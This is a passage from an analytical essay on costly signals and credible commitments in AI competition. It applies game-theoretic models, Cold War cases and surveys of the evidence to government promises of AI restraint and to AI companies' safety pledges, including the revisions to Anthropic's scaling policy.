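| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Building facilities to test AI models |
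| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Staking national prestige on defending Formosa | Promising in public to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Guarding and maintaining the base | Keeping account of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Building shelters before a possible war | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Real signals usually combine several types. Quek reports that the special infrastructure for storing nuclear weapons at allied airbases cost the United States $384 million in total. He estimates that keeping 20 warheads at one base costs about $260 million a year. Keeping them there also risks an accident or the loss of control of a weapon. A government can stop paying installments, which creates a commitment problem that a sunk cost cannot.

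Kennedy's speech of 22 October 1962 also mixed different kinds of signal. He announced a blockade of Cuba, which put his reputation at stake and was likely to bring months of expense and danger. He also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. Moving them was an immediate expense but would reduce American losses if war came, so it was a reducible cost. Four days later, just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev also learned that American forces were on higher alert and that Washington might be about to intervene in Cuba, so it is impossible to tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

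The CSET study defines costly signals less precisely than Quek does. It calls a signal costly if the sender would incur a cost for failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat. This definition covers tying hands but leaves out sunk costs and installments, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. The study also lists licensing requirements for AI as a sunk cost, although companies would keep paying to comply for as long as the rules lasted. The difference matters because a later government could repeal the rules and end those payments.

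### Reassurance and threats

A state has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight when it makes a threat, and to exaggerate how compatible its goals are with its rival's when it offers reassurance. Most proposals for restraint on AI depend on reassurance, which Yoder argues is the harder of the two.

Shifts in power make a state's intentions harder to read. A rising state may cooperate only because others can still punish it. For instance, a country that depends on imported chips might accept limits on AI today and drop them once it can make its own. Good behaviour under pressure is therefore poor evidence of what a rising state will do later. Its growing power also makes its threats more believable, since it will be better able to fight in the future.

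Cooperative signals also tend to leave the sender vulnerable. A resolved state risks little by staking its reputation on a threat, because it intends to carry the threat out. But a government that stops training large AI models falls behind if its rival continues, even if its own intentions are good. Some restrained governments will therefore refuse to stop, as in the game when signalling lowers the sender's payoff by 12, so an observer cannot treat refusal as proof of aggression.

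In Yoder's account, the receiver may still not know which issue motivates the sender's behaviour. A government that regulates chatbots strictly may care mainly about what its citizens read, so its rules may be weak evidence that it would limit military AI. In bargaining, by contrast, a state has reason to reveal which issues matter most to it, since it wants concessions on those.

On this account, reassurance is possible only if the receiver is still unsure of the sender, the sender's goals are not too far from the receiver's, and the receiver can hurt or slow the sender if it remains suspicious. American export controls on chips may be an example of such a measure. A state that could neither hurt its rival nor slow it down would give the rival little reason to reassure it.

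### Signalling by a rule fixed in advance

In the game above, the rival learns from the signal because an aggressive sender would not make the sacrifice it requires. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the size of the sacrifice hardly matters.

In Sawada and colleagues' model, a challenger wants something that a defender holds. The defender is resolved if it values the object enough to fight for it, and unresolved otherwise. Normally, a defender learns which it is before deciding whether to signal, so the signal must be burdensome enough to deter an unresolved defender from sending it. In this model, before the defender learns how much it will care, it chooses a rule that fixes which action it will take if it is resolved and which if it is unresolved. It remains free to fight or back down when the challenge comes. Because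 the rule links the action to the defender's resolve, the two actions only have to look different, and the defender can use the least burdensome visible one.

A costly action, such as an expensive military exercise, can then even mean that a defender is unresolved, when people would expect it to show resolve. Suppose a defender has an 80 per cent chance of turning out resolved, and the signal costs 1. The expected cost is 0.8 if the defender signals only when resolved, but 0.2 if it signals only when unresolved. The better rule is therefore to signal only when unresolved.

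Tying hands still serves the defender better if it can make backing down damaging enough to itself, because it suffers that damage only if it is challenged and backs down. But this can lock a state that would otherwise have conceded into a war. If backing down does little damage, states that lack resolve bluff, challengers test threats, and some of them meet a defender that fights. In that case, Sawada and colleagues find that signalling by a fixed rule leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely.

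They see the beginnings of such rules in the American DEFCON system, which matches levels of threat to prepared military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the Soviet Union would notice at once if American forces lowered their alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts.

The theory depends on the defender keeping to its rule, but a state that finds itself unresolved will want to act as a resolved one would. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could prevent this, but they offer existing arrangements only as building blocks, and the paper doesn't test its model against history. The model also concerns deterrence, so applying it to AI restraint extends it beyond its original subject. For example, a law could require an independent regulator to publish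 a notice whenever it allowed a developer to exceed a training limit. The notice would cost almost nothing, and its absence would reassure other countries, provided that they trusted the regulator to apply the law and could find out if it had not.

### How people read signals

Jervis doubted early on that the sacrifice a signal requires explains how states respond to it. In 1970 he observed that Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 required little sacrifice and did little to improve America's military position. A bluffing government could have made the same moves, yet states send such signals all the time. Historical evidence for audience costs is also thin. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

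In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders reading an adversary's signals fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and see more planning and central control in the adversary's behaviour than there is. They also tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. An American official might therefore think everybody knows that a new AI model is a commercial product, while a Chinese official sees its release as part of a national plan.

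Experiments support part of this. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports a signalling game played for real rewards by one group over the internet and another in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experimenter randomly gave some senders high resolve, and those senders were more likely to pay for a signal, so the payment did carry information. However, receivers were just as likely to back down without the costly signal as with it. Among receivers who saw a threat that had cost nothing, 51 per cent on the internet and 56 per cent in the laboratory backed down.

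The signal in that study cost only 2 on a scale of 10, which may be part of the reason. In December 2017 Quek ran four further experiments with 1,707 American adults, one for each type of cost. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from some territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

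| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs made threats more believable. For installment costs, the difference in ratings between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could easily have been chance. A low cost helped only when the sender could recover it. Otherwise, threats with a low cost were rated slightly less believable than free ones, though this difference could also have been chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. A developer that spends a token amount on safety may similarly fail to persuade anyone.

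The comparison between types of signal is weaker than the comparison between costs. A threat with a cost of 0 was the same in all four experiments, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the question therefore shifted opinion more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. Respondents also judged imaginary countries, which removed the prior beliefs that matter so much in practice.

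Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, study how people's existing beliefs affect their response to signals. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals drove opinion further apart. If the same holds for AI, a Chinese pause in training would mostly reassure Americans who already thought that China wanted to be careful.

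Conciliatory acts face a psychological obstacle as well as the strategic ones that Yoder describes. In a survey experiment with a representative American sample, *Quick on the Draw* found that people believed another state was hostile when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not believe it was conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part. Haste may make this worse, since Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that intuition favours standing firm, while careful thought leads towards diplomacy.

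Receivers can also be too trusting. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Receivers trusted promises that took more effort more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. Effort separates honest from dishonest senders only if dishonest ones find it less worthwhile. A long safety report can impress readers without meeting that condition, because a careless company can pay people to write one.

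Nearly all the participants in these experiments were ordinary people, most of them American. Officials with intelligence reports and colleagues to challenge them might do better. Quek mentions one study in which a sample of elites reacted to costly signals much as the public had, which is some reason to take the results seriously. However, none of the experiments tested how people assess a rival's AI programme.

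### Signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* examined three AI cases: signals about military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. Its examples date from 2023, and later events have made some of them easier to judge.

Much of the signalling about military AI consists of public statements of principle. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by making the statement, and neither could easily check the other's command systems. The statement is believable mainly because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. A promise to stop developing a profitable or militarily useful model is harder to believe, because whoever makes it has a reason to break it.

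"Democratic AI" meant building human rights and privacy into the rules for AI. The message was intended to show commitment to certain values, but CSET saw that it could alienate partners that did not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. The message was also not durable. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A foreign government that had treated the order as a lasting American commitment would have misjudged how easily a successor could undo it.

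In the company case, Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue to avoid setting off a rush. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was helping to oversee a competitor of Anthropic while praising it.

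Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given a similar account on a podcast. According to NDTV, he said an early release might have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months", and reports that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision.

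That was a real sacrifice if his account is right, and an aggressive company would have been reluctant to make it. But a company with an unfinished product or too few chips would also have waited. Rivals didn't know about the sacrifice in 2022, so they could not respond to it, and the evidence for the motive is still largely the company's own word. The delay also ended once a competitor had launched first, so it is stronger evidence that the company would avoid starting a race than that it would stay out of one. Even so, outsiders can date a product launch, so a delay is easier to judge than many of the safety pledges companies have published since 2023.

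### One act, several audiences

A company that delays a model sends a signal to voters, investors and competitors at once, which can make the signal more informative. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) presents a model in which a politician's symbolic act shows one group that the politician is on its side and another that the politician is not. Both groups believe the act because it earns the second group's disapproval. A politician who pretends to support gun rights, for example, will struggle later to get gun owners to campaign for stricter laws. The signal works only if the audiences expect the politician's real views to affect policy and the offended group matters nearly as much as the other.

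When a company delays a model, investors can be the offended group. If they pay less for the company's shares as a result, voters and regulators have some reason to believe that the company is serious. In the earlier game, a loss worth 8 would be enough. If the company instead announces that its model is too dangerous to release, investors may infer that the model is extremely powerful and pay more for the shares, while competitors may infer that they have fallen behind and speed up. A company with no interest in safety could profit from the same announcement, so regulators should treat it as weak evidence that the company is serious.

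Governments can also send mixed signals. A president may tell voters that the country must win the AI race while telling Beijing that both sides should slow down, and each audience can hear what the other was told. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that public and private messages can reinforce each other, but they can also conflict. If a government promises restraint while its largest AI developer doubles its chip orders, a rival will probably give more weight to the orders than to the promise.

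Rivals may treat an AI system's mistake as a signal. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of a human one, because they want to punish the rival for handing over the decision. The accident is then evidence of how much control the rival gave up, but not of any wish to attack.

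### Questions for someone reading a signal

Suppose a rival government announces that for six months its companies will train no model larger than those they already have. An analyst could work through these questions before deciding what to make of it:

1. Would an aggressive government in the same position announce this too? It might, if its companies were short of chips or had just finished a large training run and needed time to turn the result into products.
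2. What does the halt cost, and who pays? Leaving data centres idle for half a year would be very expensive. Using them to serve customers or run smaller experiments might cost almost nothing.
3. What happens if the government breaks its word? A penalty means little if nobody would detect the breach, or if the government itself decides whether to impose it.
4. Can the people making the announcement bind the people who would have to comply? If the companies have not agreed and no law obliges them to, the announcement is only a forecast of what they will do.
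5. Who else is the announcement for? If it pleases the government's voters and investors, it could be worth making for their sake alone.
6. Does it concern the danger that the analyst cares about? A limit on size says nothing about how the military uses existing models.
7. Had the government said beforehand when it would call a halt? If its rules require one whenever its inspectors find a serious fault, the halt may be a sign of trouble in its laboratories and not an offer to its rivals.
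8. What would the analyst expect to see in six months if the halt were sincere, and what if it were not? It helps to write both answers down now. An analyst who would dismiss the government's good behaviour as a trick, and take its bad behaviour as proof, has stopped learning anything from what it does.

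## Making a government's promise of restraint hold

Even if an analyst who works through these questions concludes that the halt is sincere, the rival could still break its word in a few years if AI has by then made it too strong for anyone to punish.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives two reasons why states may fight when both would do better to settle. One is that each side hides or misstates its strength and resolve, which costly signals can partly fix. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that know each other's motives perfectly and whose motives never change. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a deal to do so. Repetition doesn't help, because whoever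 is cheated first is dead and can't retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would likewise end the repeated game between AI rivals.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces several commitment problems, including preventive war, to large and rapid shifts in power. Because fighting is destructive, there is always some bargain that both sides would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger may be unable to commit to keeping it.

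A small example shows why the size of the shift in power matters. Two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each expects 40 from fighting, or 50 if they settle and share the savings equally. If one state's chance of winning a war will rise to 60 per cent next year, the declining state can then expect 32 from a war and 42 from a new bargain. It waits, because 42 is more than the 40 it expects from fighting today. If the chance will rise to 95 per cent, the declining state can expect only 14 from a bargain next year, so it has reason to fight now. The rising state could offer it 45 permanently, which would leave both better off than a war would. But both know that the rising state will be able to take 86 next year.

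Better information doesn't solve this problem, and it can make war more likely. Powell points out that as Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, it became convinced that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

### The Baruch Plan and who had to go first

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Americans would have handed over their know-how first, then their nuclear plants and fissile materials, and last their military laboratories and finished bombs. The process could have taken years. But the authority's first task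 was to survey the world's uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its last bomb.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of ratifying the ban. Each state would then pass laws to punish its own violators. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko wanted to consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force.

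Both governments had reason to fear going first. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy to hide its factories and bases from American bombers, and Baruch's plan would have ended that secrecy while the United States still had atomic bombs. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Gromyko's plan would have taken the bomb away and left the United States without a way to check whether anybody else was building one. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that a country asked to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could have asked for the same before giving up its secrecy. Baruch offered it a series of stages, but nothing it could keep if the Americans stopped halfway.

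A U.N. commission adopted the Baruch Plan 10-0 at Lake Success on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

A better order of concessions might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor began working days before the vote. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that in November 1946 he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position. Gromyko proposed an inspectorate in June 1947, but forty years later he wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American officials never considered changing the staged transfer. The case shows how the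 order of steps can make an offer unacceptable, but not whether a different order would have produced a deal.

Goldschmidt adds two details that bear on AI. The first is that the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and he thinks it could not have hidden a significant number of them. Once arsenals had grown to tens of thousands, nobody could have checked a declaration of complete disarmament, which is a reason to negotiate limits early. The second is that in July 1946, while Baruch's offer was under negotiation, Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries. Britain, a wartime partner, lost access to American work and within months secretly decided to build its own bomb. A rival that received a promise from an American president would have had to ask whether Congress was bound by it.

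### A promise about power that nobody has yet

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival (which they call "trampling"), even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. This promise would be harder to believe than Baruch's. It would limit only how the United States used such AI, so the country could keep building it.

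Other researchers wrote shorter pieces on restraint and related ideas at about the same time. Patell and Guest list Lonergan and Jensen's *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in January 2026. They also list two February 2026 pieces by RAND researchers, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and Frelinger and Mueller's *Navigating the AGI Transition*, which calls for a "rideout" strategy. Patell and Guest examine the theory in more depth, and claim only that restraint is plausible enough to compare with other ways of avoiding a war.

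Patell and Guest argue that a government's promise about American AI matters even though companies build it, because the government can buy what they make. They note that the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also think the companies are more closely tied to the government than they are. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

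Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the United States, like any rising state, might behave well only while others can punish it. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial if AI makes the country far richer. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government that is sincere now may lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Fearon's argument depends only on the first problem, because he assumes that states' aims don't change.

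### Why paying now proves nothing

In Patell and Guest's model, a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state first sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by $m$. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses $c$. If the rival waits, the state gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. If the state uses it, the rival loses $V_B$, which is more than $c$.

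The next table uses invented numbers to show what an aggressive state would receive if its signal cost 20 and its rival had waited.

| How the state bears the cost | Keeps its promise | Breaks it for a gain of 15 | Breaks it for a gain of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty for breaking the promise (tying hands) | 0 | −5 | 180 |
| Deposit returned if it keeps the promise (reducible) | 0 | −5 | 180 |
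| Payment it makes in any case (sunk or installment) | −20 | −5 | 180 |

A penalty of 20 deters the state from breaking its promise for a gain of 15, because keeping the promise leaves it with 0 and breaking it leaves it with −5. The same penalty fails against a gain of 200. A penalty or deposit must be at least as large as the gain, or $V_D \leq m$. The payment in the last row fails in both cases because the state loses the 20 whether or not it keeps the promise, so breaking it always leaves the state better off by the full value of the gain.

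Such a payment might still be useful if only a restrained state would make it, but an aggressive state is willing to pay more. A restrained state will pay at most $c$, the amount it saves by avoiding a war. An aggressive state will pay up to $c + V_D$, because it avoids the same war and also gets to dominate its rival. If a war would cost 30 and dominance is worth 200, the limits are 30 and 230. The aggressive state can therefore match any payment the restrained state is willing to make, then wait until it can dominate its rival.

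The earlier signalling game gave the same result once the prize was a decisive strategic advantage. Here the result also depends on assuming that war would be equally bad for both types of state. A restrained state could outbid an aggressive one only if war would be worse for the restrained state by more than the value of dominance.

Unlike most signals, a large enough penalty leads both types of state to make the promise and keep it, so the rival never learns which type it faces but doesn't need to.

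Patell and Guest then add a probability $p$ that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival holds back only if $p \leq c/V_B$. If the rival would lose 30 in a war ($c$) and 300 by being trampled ($V_B$), it will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance that the other state turns aggressive. A 3 per cent chance each year adds up to about 14 per cent over five years, which is above that limit.

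That condition applies only if the penalty is too small to stop the new government. The model implies that a penalty above $V_D$ also restrains an aggressive government, including one that became aggressive after making the promise. The penalty should therefore exceed what the most aggressive plausible successor would gain from dominance, because the government that signs may not want dominance.

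### Whether reputation is penalty enough

The most familiar penalty is the audience cost a president would face for publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty and then breaking that promise. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), Takei concluded from a survey experiment concerned with East Asia that audience costs can make assurances credible. Evidence about voters at home is less consistent. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, and Quek found a similar effect in 2017. When Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023, they did not find the effect.

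Even if the effect is real, Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain by it, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Some penalty would remain, since a country that could prosper peacefully would be giving up its good reputation to rule as a tyrant, but it would be closer to the penalty of 20 than to one of 200.

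### Remedies that don't rely on reputation

Patell and Guest describe several ways to raise the penalty or make the promise harder to break. They don't score them, but their arguments support roughly these judgements:

| Remedy | Strength against a large gain | Feasibility | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in escrow | High, if the holder can keep them | Low | Mostly |
| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | Low | High | The text, but hardly the model's behaviour |
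| Limits built into hardware | Medium | Low for several years | Only with new technology |
| Institutional checks | Low to medium | Medium | Public laws yes, secret programmes no |
| Guarantees that remove the option | Very high, if complete | Very low | Hardly at all |

**Escrow.** The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the third party had to return them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the United States could house in a country that it doesn't control and go on using remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take back its chips. If the host had only a 50 per cent chance of keeping or destroying them in time, the deposit would have to be worth more than 400 to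 outweigh a gain of 200. The United States would also need to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause, which is a second commitment problem.

The deposit also has to keep its value. AI could make a sum that is large today seem small, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even depositing treasured historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

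**Model specifications.** A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer intends an AI system to behave. Developers could include a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, and the government could require a public process for changing the rule and closer monitoring of any model without it. This is cheap and could start soon, but it would make the promise harder to break more than it would penalise the government for breaking it. Developers can't yet make models follow a specification reliably, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse requests. To trust the promise, a rival would also have to rule out secret models without the rule.

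**Hardware.** Designers have proposed chips with built-in mechanisms that could stop AI systems from acquiring certain dangerous capabilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. A more basic weakness is that even an AI system with no military skills could speed up physics or engineering research that could lead to weapons.

**Institutional checks.** Congress could make it harder for a president to strike first. But presidents have used force without its approval in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025, and bills to revise the law on war powers failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The wording of a new law could also leave gaps. The 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. A strike by autonomous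 weapons that lasted an afternoon might not count. Covert action is another gap, since a president can keep an operation secret from most of Congress indefinitely.

These checks do little to reduce what a government could gain from aggression, but they make it less likely to turn aggressive later. If a president has a 20 per cent chance of turning aggressive, a rival that tolerates at most a 10 per cent risk will attack. If Congress must also agree, and has an independent 20 per cent chance of turning aggressive, the risk falls to 4 per cent. In practice the two chances would probably not be independent, because the same crisis or temptation could sway both.

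A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, or nearly so. One version is the engineer Eric Drexler's "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The rival would need proof that most of the American arsenal consisted of such weapons and that nobody could fool their sensors. Limits on where a weapon can operate may be easier to agree on, since it is easier to build a missile that detects its own position than one that detects who started a war. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent, but they constrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

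Another version would guarantee that American AI systems can't or won't help to dominate other countries. The guarantee would have to cover successor systems, so each system would have to refuse to help build a new one without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this could itself be dangerous. Being able to change an AI system's goals is an important protection against accidents, and a permanent lock could preserve bad principles as well as good ones.

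None of these remedies is enough if a rival is sure it faces a determined aggressor. Patell and Guest propose combining several of them, starting with those that need no new technology. Combining remedies helps if they fail for different reasons, but model specifications and hardware limits share a weakness. The government that promises to respect them is also best placed to build a system without them.

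### Letting a machine enforce the promise

Someone has to impose the penalty, and a third party may back down if threatened. Patell and Guest consider a mechanism that would impose it automatically. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, the mechanism would cut power to important military data centres.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision, known as snapback. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto so that no great power could shield a violator. Snapback kept the veto, but a permanent member could use it to block continued relief and so bring the sanctions back.

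Research on nuclear threats suggests that automation can make a commitment more believable. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examines whether automated launch systems help a state coerce others. In a War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. If a computer would carry it out, nobody in Moscow would have to make that choice at the last moment. *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons*, a summary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), reports that Schwartz and Horowitz found automated threats more credible than the same threats under human control. It also reports that the systems increase the risk of nuclear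 war.

The finding comes from a survey experiment about threats, so it is only indirect evidence about promises of restraint. But automation makes both believable for the same reason, which is that nobody can stop the machine from acting. This also makes both dangerous, because the machine may be wrong. To deter a state from breaking its promise for a gain of 200, the penalty must be at least 200, and the state would lose that amount in a false alarm as well. If the system has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 per cent. An adversary might also fake the evidence of a first strike in order to disable American forces just before attacking them.

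An override would reduce these risks, but an aggressive government could use it to escape the penalty. Patell and Guest point out that the penalty could temporarily lock assets instead of destroying them. A lock seems better for an automatic penalty, because people can then correct a mistake. It would have to last long enough to make a real first strike fail, which means days or weeks for some weapons and much longer for a slow campaign of coercion.

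### A rival that is not sure

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is certain the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think restraint is much more feasible if the rival is uncertain. It might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would want to use it to dominate other countries. The promise then only has to reduce the perceived threat enough that the rival would not attack.

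The condition from the type-shift model shows how much difference this makes. A rival that would lose 30 in a war and 300 by being trampled attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 10 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will have the advantage, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of Washington abusing it is 10 per cent or less. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then abuse it. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, so the rival still attacks. A package of modest measures that lowered the last estimate to 35 per cent would bring the combined chance down to 8.75 per cent, which is low enough for the rival to hold back.

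The rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. If it thinks it can catch up within five years, the promise only has to hold for that long, and escrow with a fixed end date becomes more useful.

However, doubt can disappear quickly, and a badly chosen promise could help to remove it. If the Pentagon issued special rules for weapons derived from advanced AI, a rival might infer that it expected to have such weapons soon. In the example, if the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will get the advantage rose from 50 to 70 per cent, the total would climb back to about 12 per cent, cancelling most of the benefit. A rise to 55 per cent would leave the total just below 10 per cent. Patell and Guest expect the smaller reaction, because new rules for secret programmes are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. A general law requiring Congress to approve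 any first strike would be even weaker evidence, since its supporters have sought similar laws since long before advanced AI.

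## Making an AI company's safety pledge hold

Unlike states, companies answer to laws and courts that could hold them to a promise of restraint. But most of the safety promises frontier developers have made are voluntary. The companies wrote these promises, mostly in their own safety frameworks, and can change them.

### What a pledge consists of

A safety pledge restrains a company only if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it. Readers can judge this from what triggers the pledge, what the company must then do, who decides when that trigger has been met, who may change the pledge, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

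The power to change the text is easy to overlook. Suppose a company would gain $g$ by going ahead with a model that its framework tells it to hold back. If it simply breaks the pledge, somebody finds out with probability $p$, and it then loses $L$. If it rewrites the pledge first, it loses $a$ in criticism and trust. The company holds the model back only if

$$\min(pL,\ a) \geq g.$$

With $g = 20$, $p = 0.8$ and $L = 50$, the company would gain 20 by breaking the pledge but lose 40 on average, so it won't break it. If rewriting the pledge brings a loss of only 5, however, the company will rewrite it and then do what the original ruled out. A higher penalty for breaches wouldn't prevent this, because the company never commits a breach.

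Anthropic's framework is a good case to study because its changes are documented. The first version, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, which the company called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

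For more than two years Anthropic kept its pledge to pause but changed the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the main changes. In October 2024 the company began treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for more testing, rather than an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

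Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for example, that the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often rather than well. At least one change made the policy stricter, since from October 2024 the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is sensibly correcting a rule or loosening it because it has become burdensome, and the timing of the May 2025 change fits either explanation.

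Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. Firstpost quotes Anthropic telling Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" because of stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a second, more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

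Anthropic still judges its own risk assessments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic need not publish a change until the day it takes effect. By 8 July, it had amended the policy four more times.

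The policy sets no penalty for a breach. Employees can report violations anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. In the formula, then, $a$ was small enough for Anthropic to accept in February 2026, and the company never had to learn the value of $L$.

### When a pledge depends on rivals

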